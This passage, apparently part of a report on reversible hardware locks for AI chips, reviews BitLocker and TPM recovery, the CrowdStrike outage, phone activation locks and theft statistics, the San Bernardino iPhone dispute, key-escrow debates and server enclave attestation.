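The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. If malware replaces the second of five programs, the register ends up with a different value. Programs that run later cannot restore the expected value, because they would have to find an input that produces a particular hash, which is practically impossible. The registers reset only when the PC restarts.

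BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, uses these registers to protect its key. When BitLocker is turned on, the TPM seals the key, encrypting it and tying it to the current register values. At each later start, the TPM releases the key only if the registers reach the same values. The owner normally doesn't notice this. A thief who moves the disk to another PC or starts the laptop from a USB stick doesn't get the key, but one who just switches the laptop on gets as far as the Windows login screen.

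### Harmless changes that look like tampering

A different hash shows that something has changed, but not who changed it or why. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists many innocent events that can bring up the recovery screen, including a firmware upgrade, a new motherboard and even docking a laptop. A Lenovo or HP owner who forgets the BIOS password and pays for a new system board therefore also needs the BitLocker recovery key, because the TPM that could release the disk key was on the old board.

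A less specific measurement causes fewer false locks. Register 0 covers the firmware itself, so its value changes with every firmware update. Register 7 covers the Secure Boot settings and the keys that verified the software, so a new boot loader from the same signer does not necessarily change it. BitLocker uses register 7 when it can. Microsoft's *Percent of machines updated and successfully unlocked bitlocker recovery* explains that when BitLocker finds something unacceptable in register 7, it falls back on an older set of registers that includes register 0, and the next firmware update triggers recovery. However, the looser check also accepts old, flawed programs that Microsoft has not yet revoked.

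The owner can suspend BitLocker before a planned update. The disk stays encrypted, but Windows can start without the usual check, and the TPM afterward seals the key to the new measurements. This works only if the person or software installing the update suspends BitLocker first. Dell's *System Triggers a BitLocker Recovery After Updating the BIOS* describes three laptop models that could show the recovery screen after a firmware update through Windows Update, which did not suspend BitLocker. The same update through Dell's software caused no problem.

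Ordinary Windows updates have caused false locks too. In July 2024, a security update sent some encrypted Windows 10 and 11 PCs to the recovery screen, as TechSpot (2024) reported. Neowin's *Microsoft confirms PCs boot into BitLocker recovery after the latest Windows updates* (2025) describes similar faults in May and October 2025. The October fault mostly affected Intel PCs with a particular standby feature, but according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 BitLocker Recovery Screen* (2025), Microsoft did not explain the connection.

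In April 2026, an update again triggered BitLocker recovery prompts on a limited number of PCs and servers. Windows Central's *This update broke BitLocker for me* (2026) attributed the fault to an unusual setting that controls which measurements the TPM checks. Microsoft fixed the problem for Windows 11 in May, but Windows Report's *Windows 10 KB5094127 May Trigger BitLocker Recovery Key Prompt* (2026) reported the same warning in the notes for June's Windows 10 update.

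These faults did not damage anyone's files, and most of the PCs started normally once the owner entered the recovery key. But some Surface computers that used a nonstandard set of registers would not start Windows after firmware updates, even with the correct key, according to Microsoft's *Prompted for BitLocker recovery key after installing updates*.

Microsoft measures this kind of false lock. It counts the machines that went into recovery over 28 days and divides that count by the number of machines that tried to install a given firmware update. A company that updates AI chips could do the same and halt an update when the ratio rises.

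Microsoft also recommends finding the cause of each recovery, since a prompt for the recovery key may mean that someone has tampered with the machine. But if most prompts follow an ordinary update, people will probably get used to entering the key without checking the cause.

### Where the recovery key is kept

The recovery key is a 48-digit number, different for each device, that unlocks the disk whatever the TPM has measured. Anyone with both the key and the disk can read everything on the disk, so the safety of the files depends on where people keep copies of the key. Microsoft's instructions describe three main places to store it.

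| Where the copy is | How the owner gets it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's Microsoft account | Signs in from another device | Somebody else set up the PC, so the key is in that person's account |
| The employer's directory of users and computers | Signs in with a work account or asks the help desk | The directory is down, or nobody saved the key there |
| A printout or USB stick | Finds it | The owner loses it, or keeps it in the laptop bag that a thief takes |

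Microsoft warns that its support staff cannot retrieve or recreate a lost recovery key, so they do not examine receipts the way Dell's and Apple's staff do for firmware passwords. Users instead prove their claim to a key by signing in to an account, which a computer can check in seconds for millions of people. Account access is reasonable evidence of whose files are on the laptop, but poor evidence of who owns it.

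An organization can set Windows not to encrypt a disk until the directory has a copy of the recovery key. Microsoft's *Manage BitLocker recovery keys and user self-service options* recommends this because a help desk that lacks a copy may be unable to unlock the device without losing data. Organizations can also create a master key so they don't have to find the right number for each disk, but all those disks are exposed if someone steals it.

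Home users often have not made any such choice. BitLocker is on by default on modern PCs, and Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 no longer triggers BitLocker recovery screen* (2026) says most users are not aware of it. Recent versions of Windows 11 show a hint on the recovery screen about which Microsoft account has the key.

An owner who cannot find the key and cannot undo the change that triggered recovery has to reset the PC and lose the files. The TPM has its own reset, called clearing. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot the TPM* explains that clearing returns the TPM to an unowned state, after which Windows automatically takes ownership again. Clearing also destroys the keys that the owner created in the TPM, so the owner loses access to anything that only those keys could unlock. The owner can still unlock an encrypted disk with its recovery key.

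A thief can often reset a stolen PC too, unless something such as a firmware password prevents it. BitLocker's designers can accept that because BitLocker is meant to protect the files, which the thief doesn't get. Allowing resets also spares second-hand buyers the trouble that firmware passwords cause them. However, a smuggler has no use for the previous owner's files. A lock on an AI chip is meant to prevent use of the hardware, so a reset that anyone could perform would defeat it.

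### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and kept them from restarting properly. The update supplied 21 values to software that could handle only 20, according to American Banker's *Two key lessons from the CrowdStrike outage*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organizations that run critical services.

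Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled surgeries, and some emergency call systems stopped working. In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a published hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

BitLocker made the repair much slower, though it did not cause the outage. The official fix involved starting each computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows for repairs. On encrypted machines, this could require the recovery key. The University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024) says many administrators did not have access to the keys.

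Some organizations did not know where their recovery keys were. Others had stored them on systems that had also crashed, American Banker reports. These organizations had to repair the systems holding the keys first. If the disks in those systems were also encrypted, they needed copies of those disks' recovery keys from somewhere else, such as a printout in a safe. The consulting firm Forrester concluded that BitLocker prolonged the outage that CrowdStrike had caused.

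Even with the keys, the repair was slow because somebody usually had to go to each machine and type 48 digits without a mistake. If the whole repair took ten minutes per machine, fixing 5,000 locked PCs would take more than 800 hours of work. Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) announced a tool that automated much of the repair, but technicians still had to start the affected computers from a USB stick or similar media.

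At the accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia, hundreds of PCs and more than 100 servers had crashed. Rob Woltz, one of its engineers, remembered that a starting PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard. The firm bought scanners from an office supply store to enter the recovery keys and was running again within a few hours, TechSpot reported. This worked because the firm still had its keys. Miller (2024) found in *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage* that organizations that had not planned for BitLocker recovery paid heavily for hands-on repairs.

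CrowdStrike also offered a workaround for owners who had lost their recovery keys. American Banker points out that the workaround helped with the repairs but undermined BitLocker, which is supposed to keep out anyone without the key. Forrester advised companies to weigh the protection of disk encryption against slower recovery, but did not tell them to stop encrypting their disks.

A similar outage could affect any AI chip lock that depends on a central service. A recovery desk that can handle 1,000 requests a year may be useless if a faulty update produces 100,000 in a morning. If the desk's own computers need the same update or license server, they may be down too.

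### Recovery keys and the FBI

In early 2025, the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops. Investigators in Guam believed the laptops contained evidence of fraud in the island's pandemic unemployment program. Microsoft had copies of the keys and handed them over. Forbes' *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data Exposing Major Privacy Flaw* (2026) made the case public in January, and Neowin's *FBI bypasses "impenetrable" encryption using BitLocker keys supplied by Microsoft* called it the first publicly confirmed instance.

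Microsoft says it provides a key when it has one and the legal order is valid. It receives about 20 requests for keys a year, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*, and often cannot help because the user never saved a copy with Microsoft.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) reported that the case alarmed privacy experts and revived the argument over who controls encrypted data. Twenty requests a year is very few for a system as common as Windows. But if Microsoft can read its copies of the keys to answer a warrant, an intruder with the same access could read far more of them than warrants request.

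In the comments on Schneier's *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (2026), a reader signing as Vesselin Bontchev objected less to Microsoft storing the keys than to it storing them unencrypted. He suggested encrypting each copy with a key from the device's own TPM. This would protect the copies if someone stole only Microsoft's database. However, it would make them useless when the TPM had failed or been replaced along with the motherboard, which is when some owners need them most. The encryption might not have stopped the FBI either, since investigators had the laptops.

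Another reader defended the convenience, arguing that most people will lose a password at least once. Both readers have a point, and the owner can choose between the two risks by deciding where to keep the key. The copy is not a backdoor for a company that deliberately saves its keys with Microsoft, but it comes closer to being one for a home user who has never heard of BitLocker.

### Wrong guesses and broken TPMs

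Some owners add a PIN that the TPM requires before it releases the disk key. A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so its strength depends on limiting guesses. Windows sets current TPMs to lock after 32 wrong guesses and then allow one more every 10 minutes. At that rate, an attacker would need about 19 years to try every six-digit PIN.

Windows 10 originally allowed four-digit PINs. Microsoft gives the example of a TPM that allowed one more guess every two hours, or about 4,415 a year, so an attacker could try every four-digit PIN in a little over two years. In 2017, Microsoft raised the minimum to six digits and shortened the wait. Owners had to remember two more digits but could retry much sooner, and trying every PIN still took about eight times as long as before.

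The TPM counts wrong guesses for all its keys together, so mistakes with one key can block the use of another. A correct guess does not clear the count, because an attacker could then reset it by creating a key with a known password and using that key. An administrator can end the lockout immediately with a separate owner password, but one wrong attempt at that password blocks further attempts for 24 hours. BitLocker's default setup has no PIN and keeps working during a lockout.

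These protections fail if an attacker can learn the TPM's secret keys. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's chips generated RSA keys, a common type of public and private key pair. The keys were not random enough, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones without touching the device. Many PC makers used Infineon's TPMs. The same flaw led Estonia to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. New firmware fixed the generator, but owners still had to replace the weak keys it had already produced.

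*faulTPM* (2023) described a physical attack on the TPMs built into AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The part of the processor that runs the TPM failed to protect the TPM's secrets, which exposed the disk keys and removed the limit on guessing a PIN. The attack requires a few hours with each machine, which an owner attacking their own chip would easily have.

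## Activation locks on phones and laptops

A thief who can't read the files on a stolen PC can often still reset and sell it. Activation locks are meant to prevent that by surviving a reset. Apple introduced Activation Lock for iPhones in September 2013, and Google added a similar feature, factory reset protection, to Android in 2015. Published police figures from several cities help show how well these locks work.

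### A record on Apple's servers

Activation Lock turns on automatically with Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices. According to Apple's *Use Find My and Activation Lock for lost devices*, the company keeps a record on its activation servers that links the owner's account to the device. Whenever someone activates or restores the device, it contacts Apple to check for a lock. If there is one, finishing setup requires the account password or the device's passcode. Erasing the device does not remove the lock, because the record is on Apple's servers.

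The device checks for the lock only during activation. If Apple's servers failed, people could not set up phones, but phones already in use would keep working.

Android's factory reset protection keeps its record in a part of the phone's storage that a reset does not erase. If someone resets the phone without unlocking it first, setup requires the previous owner's Google account or screen lock. An owner who resets the phone from its own settings menu normally clears the protection, so the next owner isn't locked out. The phone's setup software enforces the lock, and flaws in that software have repeatedly let people bypass it. Google tightened the checks in Android 15, released in 2024.

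In both systems, the account holder normally decides who may use the phone. Nvidia has rejected comparisons with AI chips partly for that reason. But Apple can also remove a lock, so an owner who loses access to the account depends on Apple's judgment.

### How far the lock reduced theft

In February 2015, officials from New York, San Francisco and London announced large falls in phone theft. *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* reports that iPhone robberies fell 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco from January 2013 to December 2014. In London, thefts of smartphones from people fell 40% from the year before the lock appeared to the year after. The period for the American figures began eight months before the lock's launch, so some of the fall in those cities may have come too early for the lock to explain it. Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working*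 (2015) incorrectly described these figures as covering the 12 months after the launch.

A comparison with Samsung phones is more informative, because they were exposed to the same thieves and police but had no such lock until April 2014. CBS News' *Crime data show iPhone "kill switch" curbs thefts* gives these figures.

| City | Periods compared | Apple devices | Samsung phones |
|---|---|---|---|
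| New York | January to May 2014, against the same months of 2013 | Robberies down 19%, grand larcenies down 29% | Robberies and grand larcenies up more than 40% |
| San Francisco | Six months before and after Apple's lock | Robberies down 38% | Robberies up 12% |
| London | Six months before and after Apple's lock | Thefts down 24% | Thefts up 3% |

A general fall in crime would not explain why iPhone thefts fell while Samsung thefts rose. But some thieves may have switched to Samsung phones, in which case the fall in iPhone thefts overstates the benefit to the public. In New York, robberies of all cell phones fell 16%, compared with 25% for iPhones.

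Other American cities had weaker results. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* cites Wall Street Journal police data showing that iPhone thefts fell 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin but rose 32% in Seattle. DeGrasse, in *Does the kill switch work?*, reported that almost two years after the launch, monthly thefts in Austin and Seattle had returned to roughly their September 2013 level. Many owners had not turned the lock on because it was optional at first, and thieves could sell locked phones for parts. One 9to5Mac reader objected that a newspaper could get almost any result by choosing four cities.

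Phone thefts in San Francisco fell 50% from 2013 to 2017. But an article carried by MacSurfer noted that total larceny in the city fell 8% between 2015 and 2016, so activation locks were probably not the only cause.

London's early improvement did not last. The officials said in 2015 that thefts had halved, with 20,000 fewer victims a year. That implies about 40,000 victims a year before the lock. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024. The two counts may not cover exactly the same offenses, but thieves were still finding buyers for phones more than ten years after the lock appeared. One smuggling network had sent up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China.

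### California's reversibility rule

A 2014 California law, SB 962, requires anti-theft locks on new smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015. The state Senate passed it by 26 votes to 8, according to the California Legislature's *SB 962* (2014), a committee analysis. The final wording, in Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), requires the lock to stop an unauthorized user from making ordinary calls, sending texts or using the internet, and to survive a factory reset or a return to an older operating system. The lock does not have to block emergency calls.

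The law also requires the lock to be "reversible", so that an authorized user who gets the phone back can restore it. An earlier draft on LegiPlex, a site that tracks bills, gave this power to the "rightful owner" or someone the owner designated. The final law replaced "rightful owner" with "authorized user", which it did not define. Someone who lawfully buys a used phone may be its rightful owner, but the previous owner's account can still control the lock. The rule therefore helps a theft victim who recovers a phone more clearly than it helps a second-hand buyer. It also sets no deadline for restoring the phone and does not specify what evidence a maker may demand. A similar law for AI chips would need to settle both points. Without a deadline, a chip that takes six months to unlock would still count as reversible.

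A phone has to offer the lock during setup, but the user can decline it or turn it off at any time. A shop that knowingly sells a phone without the feature risks a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

Wireless carriers argued that hackers could use kill switches to disable phones, including those of public safety officials. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected to writing a particular technical solution into law, because technology changes faster than legislation. The law leaves the design to manufacturers and makes government requests to cut off service subject to a separate statute.

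The public may care less about reversibility than California's legislators did. In a May 2026 poll of 1,109 British adults, 83% supported permanently blocking stolen smartphones, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. A permanent block would also hurt victims whose phones the police recovered.

### Getting a locked device back

Apple has several recovery paths for owners who cannot simply sign in.

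| Recovery path | Who approves it | Evidence | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account recovery | Apple's automated system | A device, phone number or other details already linked to the account | The owner has changed phone numbers |
| Proof of purchase | Apple's support staff | A receipt that identifies the device | The owner lost the receipt or bought the device used |
| Release by an organization | The employer or school that manages the device | Access to its management system or a stored bypass code | Nobody saved the code |

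An owner who forgets the password can usually reset it from another Apple device that is still signed in. Otherwise, Apple may ask for a code sent to the owner's phone number, a code from a friend the owner chose earlier, or the security number on a payment card, according to its *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in*. An owner who can't provide enough of these must request account recovery and wait "several days or more".

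The wait gives the real owner time to stop an impostor, because signing in with the password cancels the request. Activity on any device that is still signed in also cancels it, so Apple tells owners to turn off devices they can't unlock. Otherwise, an old iPad left running could cancel the owner's own request.

Afghann (2025), in *Forgot password cannot recover reset password waiting period*, asked Apple's user forum how long the wait to reset a password would last after a child forgot it and the family no longer had the phone number on the account. Another user quoted Apple's policy that support staff cannot shorten the wait. The policy frustrates honest families, but it also prevents an impostor from persuading staff to shorten the wait.

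An owner with proof of purchase can ask Apple to remove the lock without using the account. In February 2021, Apple opened an online form for these requests (MacRumors, *Apple Launches Self-Serve Portal for Initiating Activation Lock Removal Requests*, 2021). Owners submit the device's serial number, the date and place of purchase, and a picture of the original receipt. Apple excludes devices marked as lost or managed by an organization. Unlocking erases the device, so an impostor who fools the staff gets a working phone but not the owner's photos.

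Apple does not publish a full list of the documents it accepts. A user answering *Documents needed to remove Activation Lock* (2025), a question on the same forum, said people's experience suggested Apple usually wanted an original receipt from an official seller. As with firmware passwords on older Macs, this requirement shuts out many honest second-hand buyers.

An owner whose recovery request is refused can lose far more than a phone. In April 2025, the Washington Post reported that Michael Mathews was suing Apple for at least $5 million and access to about two terabytes of his data. A thief had stolen his iPhone and locked him out of his Apple account. Such cases are hard for a recovery desk because a thief who has changed the password can look more like the owner in the company's records than the real owner does.

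Employers and schools can use a separate procedure for the devices they manage. Apple's guide for organizations recommends a lock that the organization's management system controls directly through Apple's servers. The alternative is to let employees lock work devices to their personal accounts, but a device stays locked to the account if the employee leaves without signing out. To prepare for that, the management system collects a bypass code from the device. An iPhone or iPad makes the code available for at most 15 days after the organization first takes control of it, and the system can never collect it after that.

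An administrator may still be able to remove the lock through Apple's portal for organizations, but only if the organization registered the device before the lock was turned on and has not since released it. An organization that releases retired laptops before checking them for locks would therefore lose this option. An organization that changes management systems also has to transfer its stored codes to the new one. As with an expired Surface certificate, nobody may notice the loss until someone wants to pass the device on.

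### Locked devices sent for recycling

Peter Schindler, founder of The Wireless Alliance, a recycler in Colorado, told the repair company iFixit in 2019 that his company received 4,000 to 6,000 locked iPhones a month and had to scrap them or take them apart. Some may have been stolen, but a recycler cannot tell those from phones whose owners forgot to sign out.

In 2019 Apple extended the lock to Macs, where it works on models with the company's T2 security chip or its own processors. In January 2023, Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that recyclers were breaking up MacBooks only a couple of years old, some of which cost as much as $3,000 new. John Bumstead, who refurbishes MacBooks, complained that recyclers were destroying the main circuit boards of locked machines. On these Macs the board holds the processor and storage, so it accounts for much of the computer's value.

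Apple advises people to check for a lock before buying a used iPhone. It says it will not accept a locked device for repair, replacement or trade-in without the original owner's password (Apple, 2025). This policy makes stolen phones harder to sell, but it also denies help to honest buyers who skipped the check.

Apple's records show which account holds each lock, so the company could in principle forward a recycler's request to the account holder. A donor who had forgotten to sign out could then release the phone in seconds, and a theft victim could refuse. But thieves already send owners fake messages much like these requests.

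### How thieves got past the lock

Many attacks on the lock target people instead of the device. Motherboard reported in 2019 that thieves phished victims for their Apple passwords, used fake receipts and invoices to pass as owners, and deceived Apple Store employees. A corrupt employee with the power to remove locks could do the same damage without forged documents. A thief holding the phone already has its serial number and can put it on a fake receipt, so checking receipts is useful only if Apple can compare them with the seller's records.

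In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the first code that runs when an iPhone starts. Apple builds this code permanently into the chip so that attackers can't change it, which also meant Apple couldn't fix the flaw with an update. The flaw affected iPhones from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017), and later turned out to affect Macs with the T2 chip as well.

The flaw let an attacker who had the phone in hand alter its software to skip the activation check. It did not by itself reveal the owner's passcode, which other hardware protected in newer phones, or change the record on Apple's servers. Many of the altered phones could not make calls over a mobile network, and restoring the original software brought the lock back, so they were worth more than scrap but less than properly unlocked phones.

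Under SB 962's rule for flaws like this, a shop can be liable for selling a phone whose lock hackers have defeated, but only if the phone's maker had already told the shop that no patch or other solution existed. The rule limits further sales but does nothing about phones already sold, and Apple released new models with its flaw for about six years before anyone published it.

### Locked parts and enforced waits

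Thieves who can't unlock a phone can still take it apart for parts. In 2024, Apple extended Activation Lock to valuable parts, including the screen, battery and face-recognition sensor. If a repairer installs a part from a phone that is locked or marked as lost, the repaired phone shows a warning, and the part may not work properly. Years earlier, a commenter on Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?* had predicted that tying parts to a phone would reduce theft but make repairs harder. The parts lock also increases the harm from a false lock, because a recycler with a donated phone that nobody can unlock now has trouble selling its screen.

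Apple has also slowed thieves who know a victim's passcode, perhaps from watching the victim enter it. Under Stolen Device Protection, introduced in 2024, changing the account password requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait, and then another scan. The passcode cannot replace either scan. During that hour, the owner can use another device to mark the phone as lost. The delay is a minor inconvenience for honest owners, since people rarely change their passwords.

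This protection was optional at first. Apple turned it on by default in 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘This is going to make a massive difference’*. A software update the same year made it harder for thieves to reset a stolen iPhone or set it up as new, according to Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026). Apple also began sharing data on stolen phones with London's Metropolitan Police. That data helped Apple identify and block outside software that thieves had used to reset phones, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026).

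Sir Mark Rowley, who heads the Metropolitan Police, said that recent data showed thieves had failed to reset the vast majority of phones stolen in London. The force's own announcement was more cautious, reporting only that a "significant number" in a recent sample had not been reactivated. Phone theft in London fell 18% in the year to May 2026, but the fall had begun in 2025, before Apple's changes, and was steepest in Westminster, where the police had concentrated their patrols. The share of stolen phones that come back into use would measure the lock's effect more directly, and the police want a law requiring phone companies to publish data on it.

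By October 2026, the Metropolitan Police had early evidence that more thieves were adapting by impersonating trusted organizations or threatening victims to get the account details that unlock a phone. A one-hour wait gives little protection against this, because an owner who is fooled or frightened may hand over the password and never cancel anything.

Waiting periods also depend on an honest owner noticing the request and objecting. If a smuggler bought AI chips through a shell company, the smuggler would be the registered owner, and no honest owner would be warned. The wait would then help only if the authorizer used it to investigate, for example by sending someone to check whether the chips were still in the data center.

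## Secure enclaves in phones and servers

A secure enclave is a protected area within a processor that keeps secrets from the rest of the device, including its operating system. A phone's enclave protects the owner's files from a thief, while a rented server's enclave protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. Researchers have repeatedly defeated server enclaves, which are closer to a lock on an AI chip because they have to resist the people who hold the hardware.

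### How an iPhone limits guessing

Apple has built a Secure Enclave into the main chip of its iPhones since 2013. The chip contains a secret number, fixed at the factory, that no software can read. The keys to the owner's files depend on both this number and the passcode. Ash, a programmer, explained in February 2016 that the main processor has to get a file's key from the Secure Enclave, which cannot supply it without the passcode. A thief who copies the encrypted storage can't test passcodes on a faster computer, because the copy lacks the chip's number.

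The thief therefore has to make every guess on the phone itself. Apple designed each check to take about 80 milliseconds, so trying all 1,000,000 six-digit passcodes would take about 22 hours without other delays. But the Secure Enclave also imposes waits that grow to an hour after repeated wrong guesses. According to Apple, restarting the phone only makes the current wait start over from the beginning.

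The owner can also set the phone to erase itself after ten wrong passcodes in a row. Entering the same wrong passcode twice counts as one attempt, and the waits between attempts make it unlikely that a child playing with the phone will reach ten. An owner who has forgotten the passcode has to erase the phone and restore the files from a backup, if there is one.

### The FBI asks for weaker firmware

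In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. One of them had used an iPhone 5c owned by his employer, the county. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but nobody had the passcode, so the lock also kept out its lawful owner. The county had paid for management software that could have cleared the passcode but had not installed it on this phone. The county had also reset the phone's iCloud password at the FBI's request, so the phone could no longer make a new backup for Apple to hand over.

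On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's system software that removed the ten-try erase and the added waits and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. With that software, the FBI could have guessed a four-digit passcode in less than 15 minutes. Only Apple could provide it, because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed.

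The iPhone 5c had no Secure Enclave, so its operating system enforced the delays between passcode attempts. On phones with an A7 or later processor, the Secure Enclave enforced them, according to Apple's security guide (quoted in Gruber, 2016). For a newer phone, the FBI might have needed changes to the Secure Enclave's firmware as well as to the operating system.

The government argued that its request was narrow because Apple could tie the software to this one phone and keep it on Apple's premises. Changing the phone's identifier in the file would break Apple's signature, so a stolen copy would not work on another phone. The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

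Apple replied that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company defeat its own product's security, and that forcing it to write code violated its right to free speech. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also warned that other requests would follow and that foreign governments could make the same demand. Manhattan's district attorney said his office alone had 175 iPhones it could not open.

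The government had the better technical argument about unlocking a single phone, since the signature would have confined the damage from a leak. Apple's argument was stronger if such requests became routine, because a permanent team that signed weakened software every week would have been a much better target for theft, bribery and forged court orders.

No court settled the question. On February 29, a judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case. On March 21, the day before the San Bernardino hearing, the government said that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the FBI had paid $900,000 to get into the phone. In 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general found that poor coordination within the FBI had delayed the search for outside help.

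Apple has since made such an order harder to carry out. Newer iPhones tie the file keys to the system software as well as the passcode, and are designed to withhold the keys if someone changes that software without the owner's approval.

### Recovery servers that Apple cannot change

Apple also runs a recovery service for the keychain, the encrypted store of an owner's passwords. An owner who loses every device can get the keychain back from Apple's servers with the passcode of an old device or a separate security code. Apple designed this service so that its staff could not open the records, whereas Microsoft can read the BitLocker recovery keys it stores.

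The device encrypts the keychain before sending it. According to Apple, opening the record requires both the owner's code and a private key held by a group of hardware security modules, which are hardened computers built to guard keys. The modules check the code independently and release the record only if the code passes a majority of the checks.

The modules allow ten tries in total. After several failures, they lock the record, and the owner has to call Apple's support staff for more tries. After the tenth failure, the modules destroy the record. The staff can help an owner who mistyped the code, but an impostor who deceives them gets only a few more guesses. Ten random guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, though an attacker's real chance is higher because many people choose predictable codes.

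Apple could have removed these protections by changing the modules' firmware to allow unlimited guesses, but such changes required administrative access cards, which Apple says it has destroyed. Any attempt to alter the firmware or extract the private key makes the modules delete the key.

Deleting the key would prevent recovery for everyone whose record depended on it. Most of them would lose nothing immediately, because their phones would still hold the keychain and could create a new record. A similar design would be much riskier for a server that issued licenses for AI chips, because deleting its only signing key would eventually stop every chip that relied on those licenses.

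Destroying the cards also prevents Apple from repairing a flaw in the modules' firmware, so it would have to set up new modules and move owners to them. This is reasonable for a service with one simple job, but a regulator whose rules change every year would find it hard to accept.

### The argument over a third key

CircleID (2016) considered whether Apple's servers could also give the police access. Apple had put its cards through a blender, but it could instead have kept one in its chief executive's safe and given another to the director of the FBI. CircleID cautioned that, unlike destroyed cards, these would need guarding. A card used to open phones for the police would have to come out of the safe for each request, and someone would have to decide whether the request was genuine.

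Governments and cryptographers had argued about this since the Clipper chip of 1993. The chip was designed to encrypt phone calls while two US government agencies each held half of its key, so neither could decrypt a call alone. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that users could keep the chip's encryption while preventing the government from reading their calls. Criminals could therefore have evaded government access, while honest users would still have been exposed to its misuse. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government abandoned the plan.

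In July 2015, Blaze and 14 other specialists published *Keys Under Doormats*, a paper against giving law enforcement guaranteed access to encrypted data. They made three main technical objections. Many modern systems discard each key after use so that a later theft reveals little, and storing keys would undo that protection. Adding access for a third party makes a system more complicated and therefore more likely to contain flaws. The stored keys would attract attackers, because one theft could expose many people. They also asked which governments would get access, since a phone sold in one country may be used in another.

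Attackers have abused lawful access before. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, the FBI said that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies and copied information covered by court-ordered requests.

Supporters of access reply that makers already protect signing keys whose theft would be just as serious. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed that each phone store its passcode encrypted with the maker's key. Investigators who had the phone and a warrant could ask the maker to decrypt the passcode. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze it, so nobody could search it secretly and give it back.

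The cryptographer Matthew Green, one of the 15, objected that a company may use its signing key only a few times a year, whereas police would need the decryption key constantly. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist in San Diego, suggested also adding a delay, so that investigators would have to hold the phone for perhaps three days before it opened. That would rule out quick, secret searches but do little to hinder a murder investigation.

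A license for an AI chip doesn't have to reveal the owner's data, so the privacy objections apply less to it. Green's objection applies more, because a license server would sign messages all day and its key could not be kept in a safe, as a company could do with a key it uses twice a year.

### How a server proves what it is running

A company that rents a server normally has to trust whoever runs it, because an administrator can read the machine's memory. Intel introduced SGX in 2015 to protect part of a program in encrypted memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. Nvidia added similar protection to its H100 GPU in 2023, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

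The customer checks the protection by attestation before sending any data:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software it is loading into the enclave.
2. The customer sends a random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the random number and the version of its own firmware.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the report with a list of acceptable software and firmware.

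The signature is useful only if the customer can trace it to a real processor. On Intel servers, each processor has its own certification key, which certifies the key that signs the reports. According to enclaive, a supplier of confidential computing software, Intel publishes a certificate for each certification key and a list of revoked certificates. On AMD servers, a security processor on the same chip signs the reports.

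An Nvidia GPU signs a report about itself, but a program on the server's main processor controls the GPU and sends it work, so the customer needs trustworthy reports from both. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker who takes attestation keys from the main processor can also use them to defeat Nvidia's protection.

### Replacing trust after a flaw

Intel uses the term trusted computing base, or TCB, for everything that an enclave's security depends on. The TCB includes the processor's circuits, its firmware and some settings. Intel says that most of the TCB can be updated, but the circuits and the keys stored in fuses cannot change after manufacture.

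When Intel finds a flaw in a part it can update, it starts what it calls TCB recovery. It releases corrected firmware with a higher security version number. Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, describes this number as a form of rollback protection. After the update, the processor computes new credentials from its permanent secret and the new number:

new key = derive(chip secret, version number)

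An attacker who stole the old key cannot use it to calculate the new one, and the old firmware cannot produce it either. Intel issues certificates for the new keys and tells verifiers, the parties that check attestation reports, to treat the old version as out of date. The owner gets a trustworthy machine again without sending it back to the factory. The owner also doesn't have to prove ownership, because a thief who installed the update would only make the machine safer.

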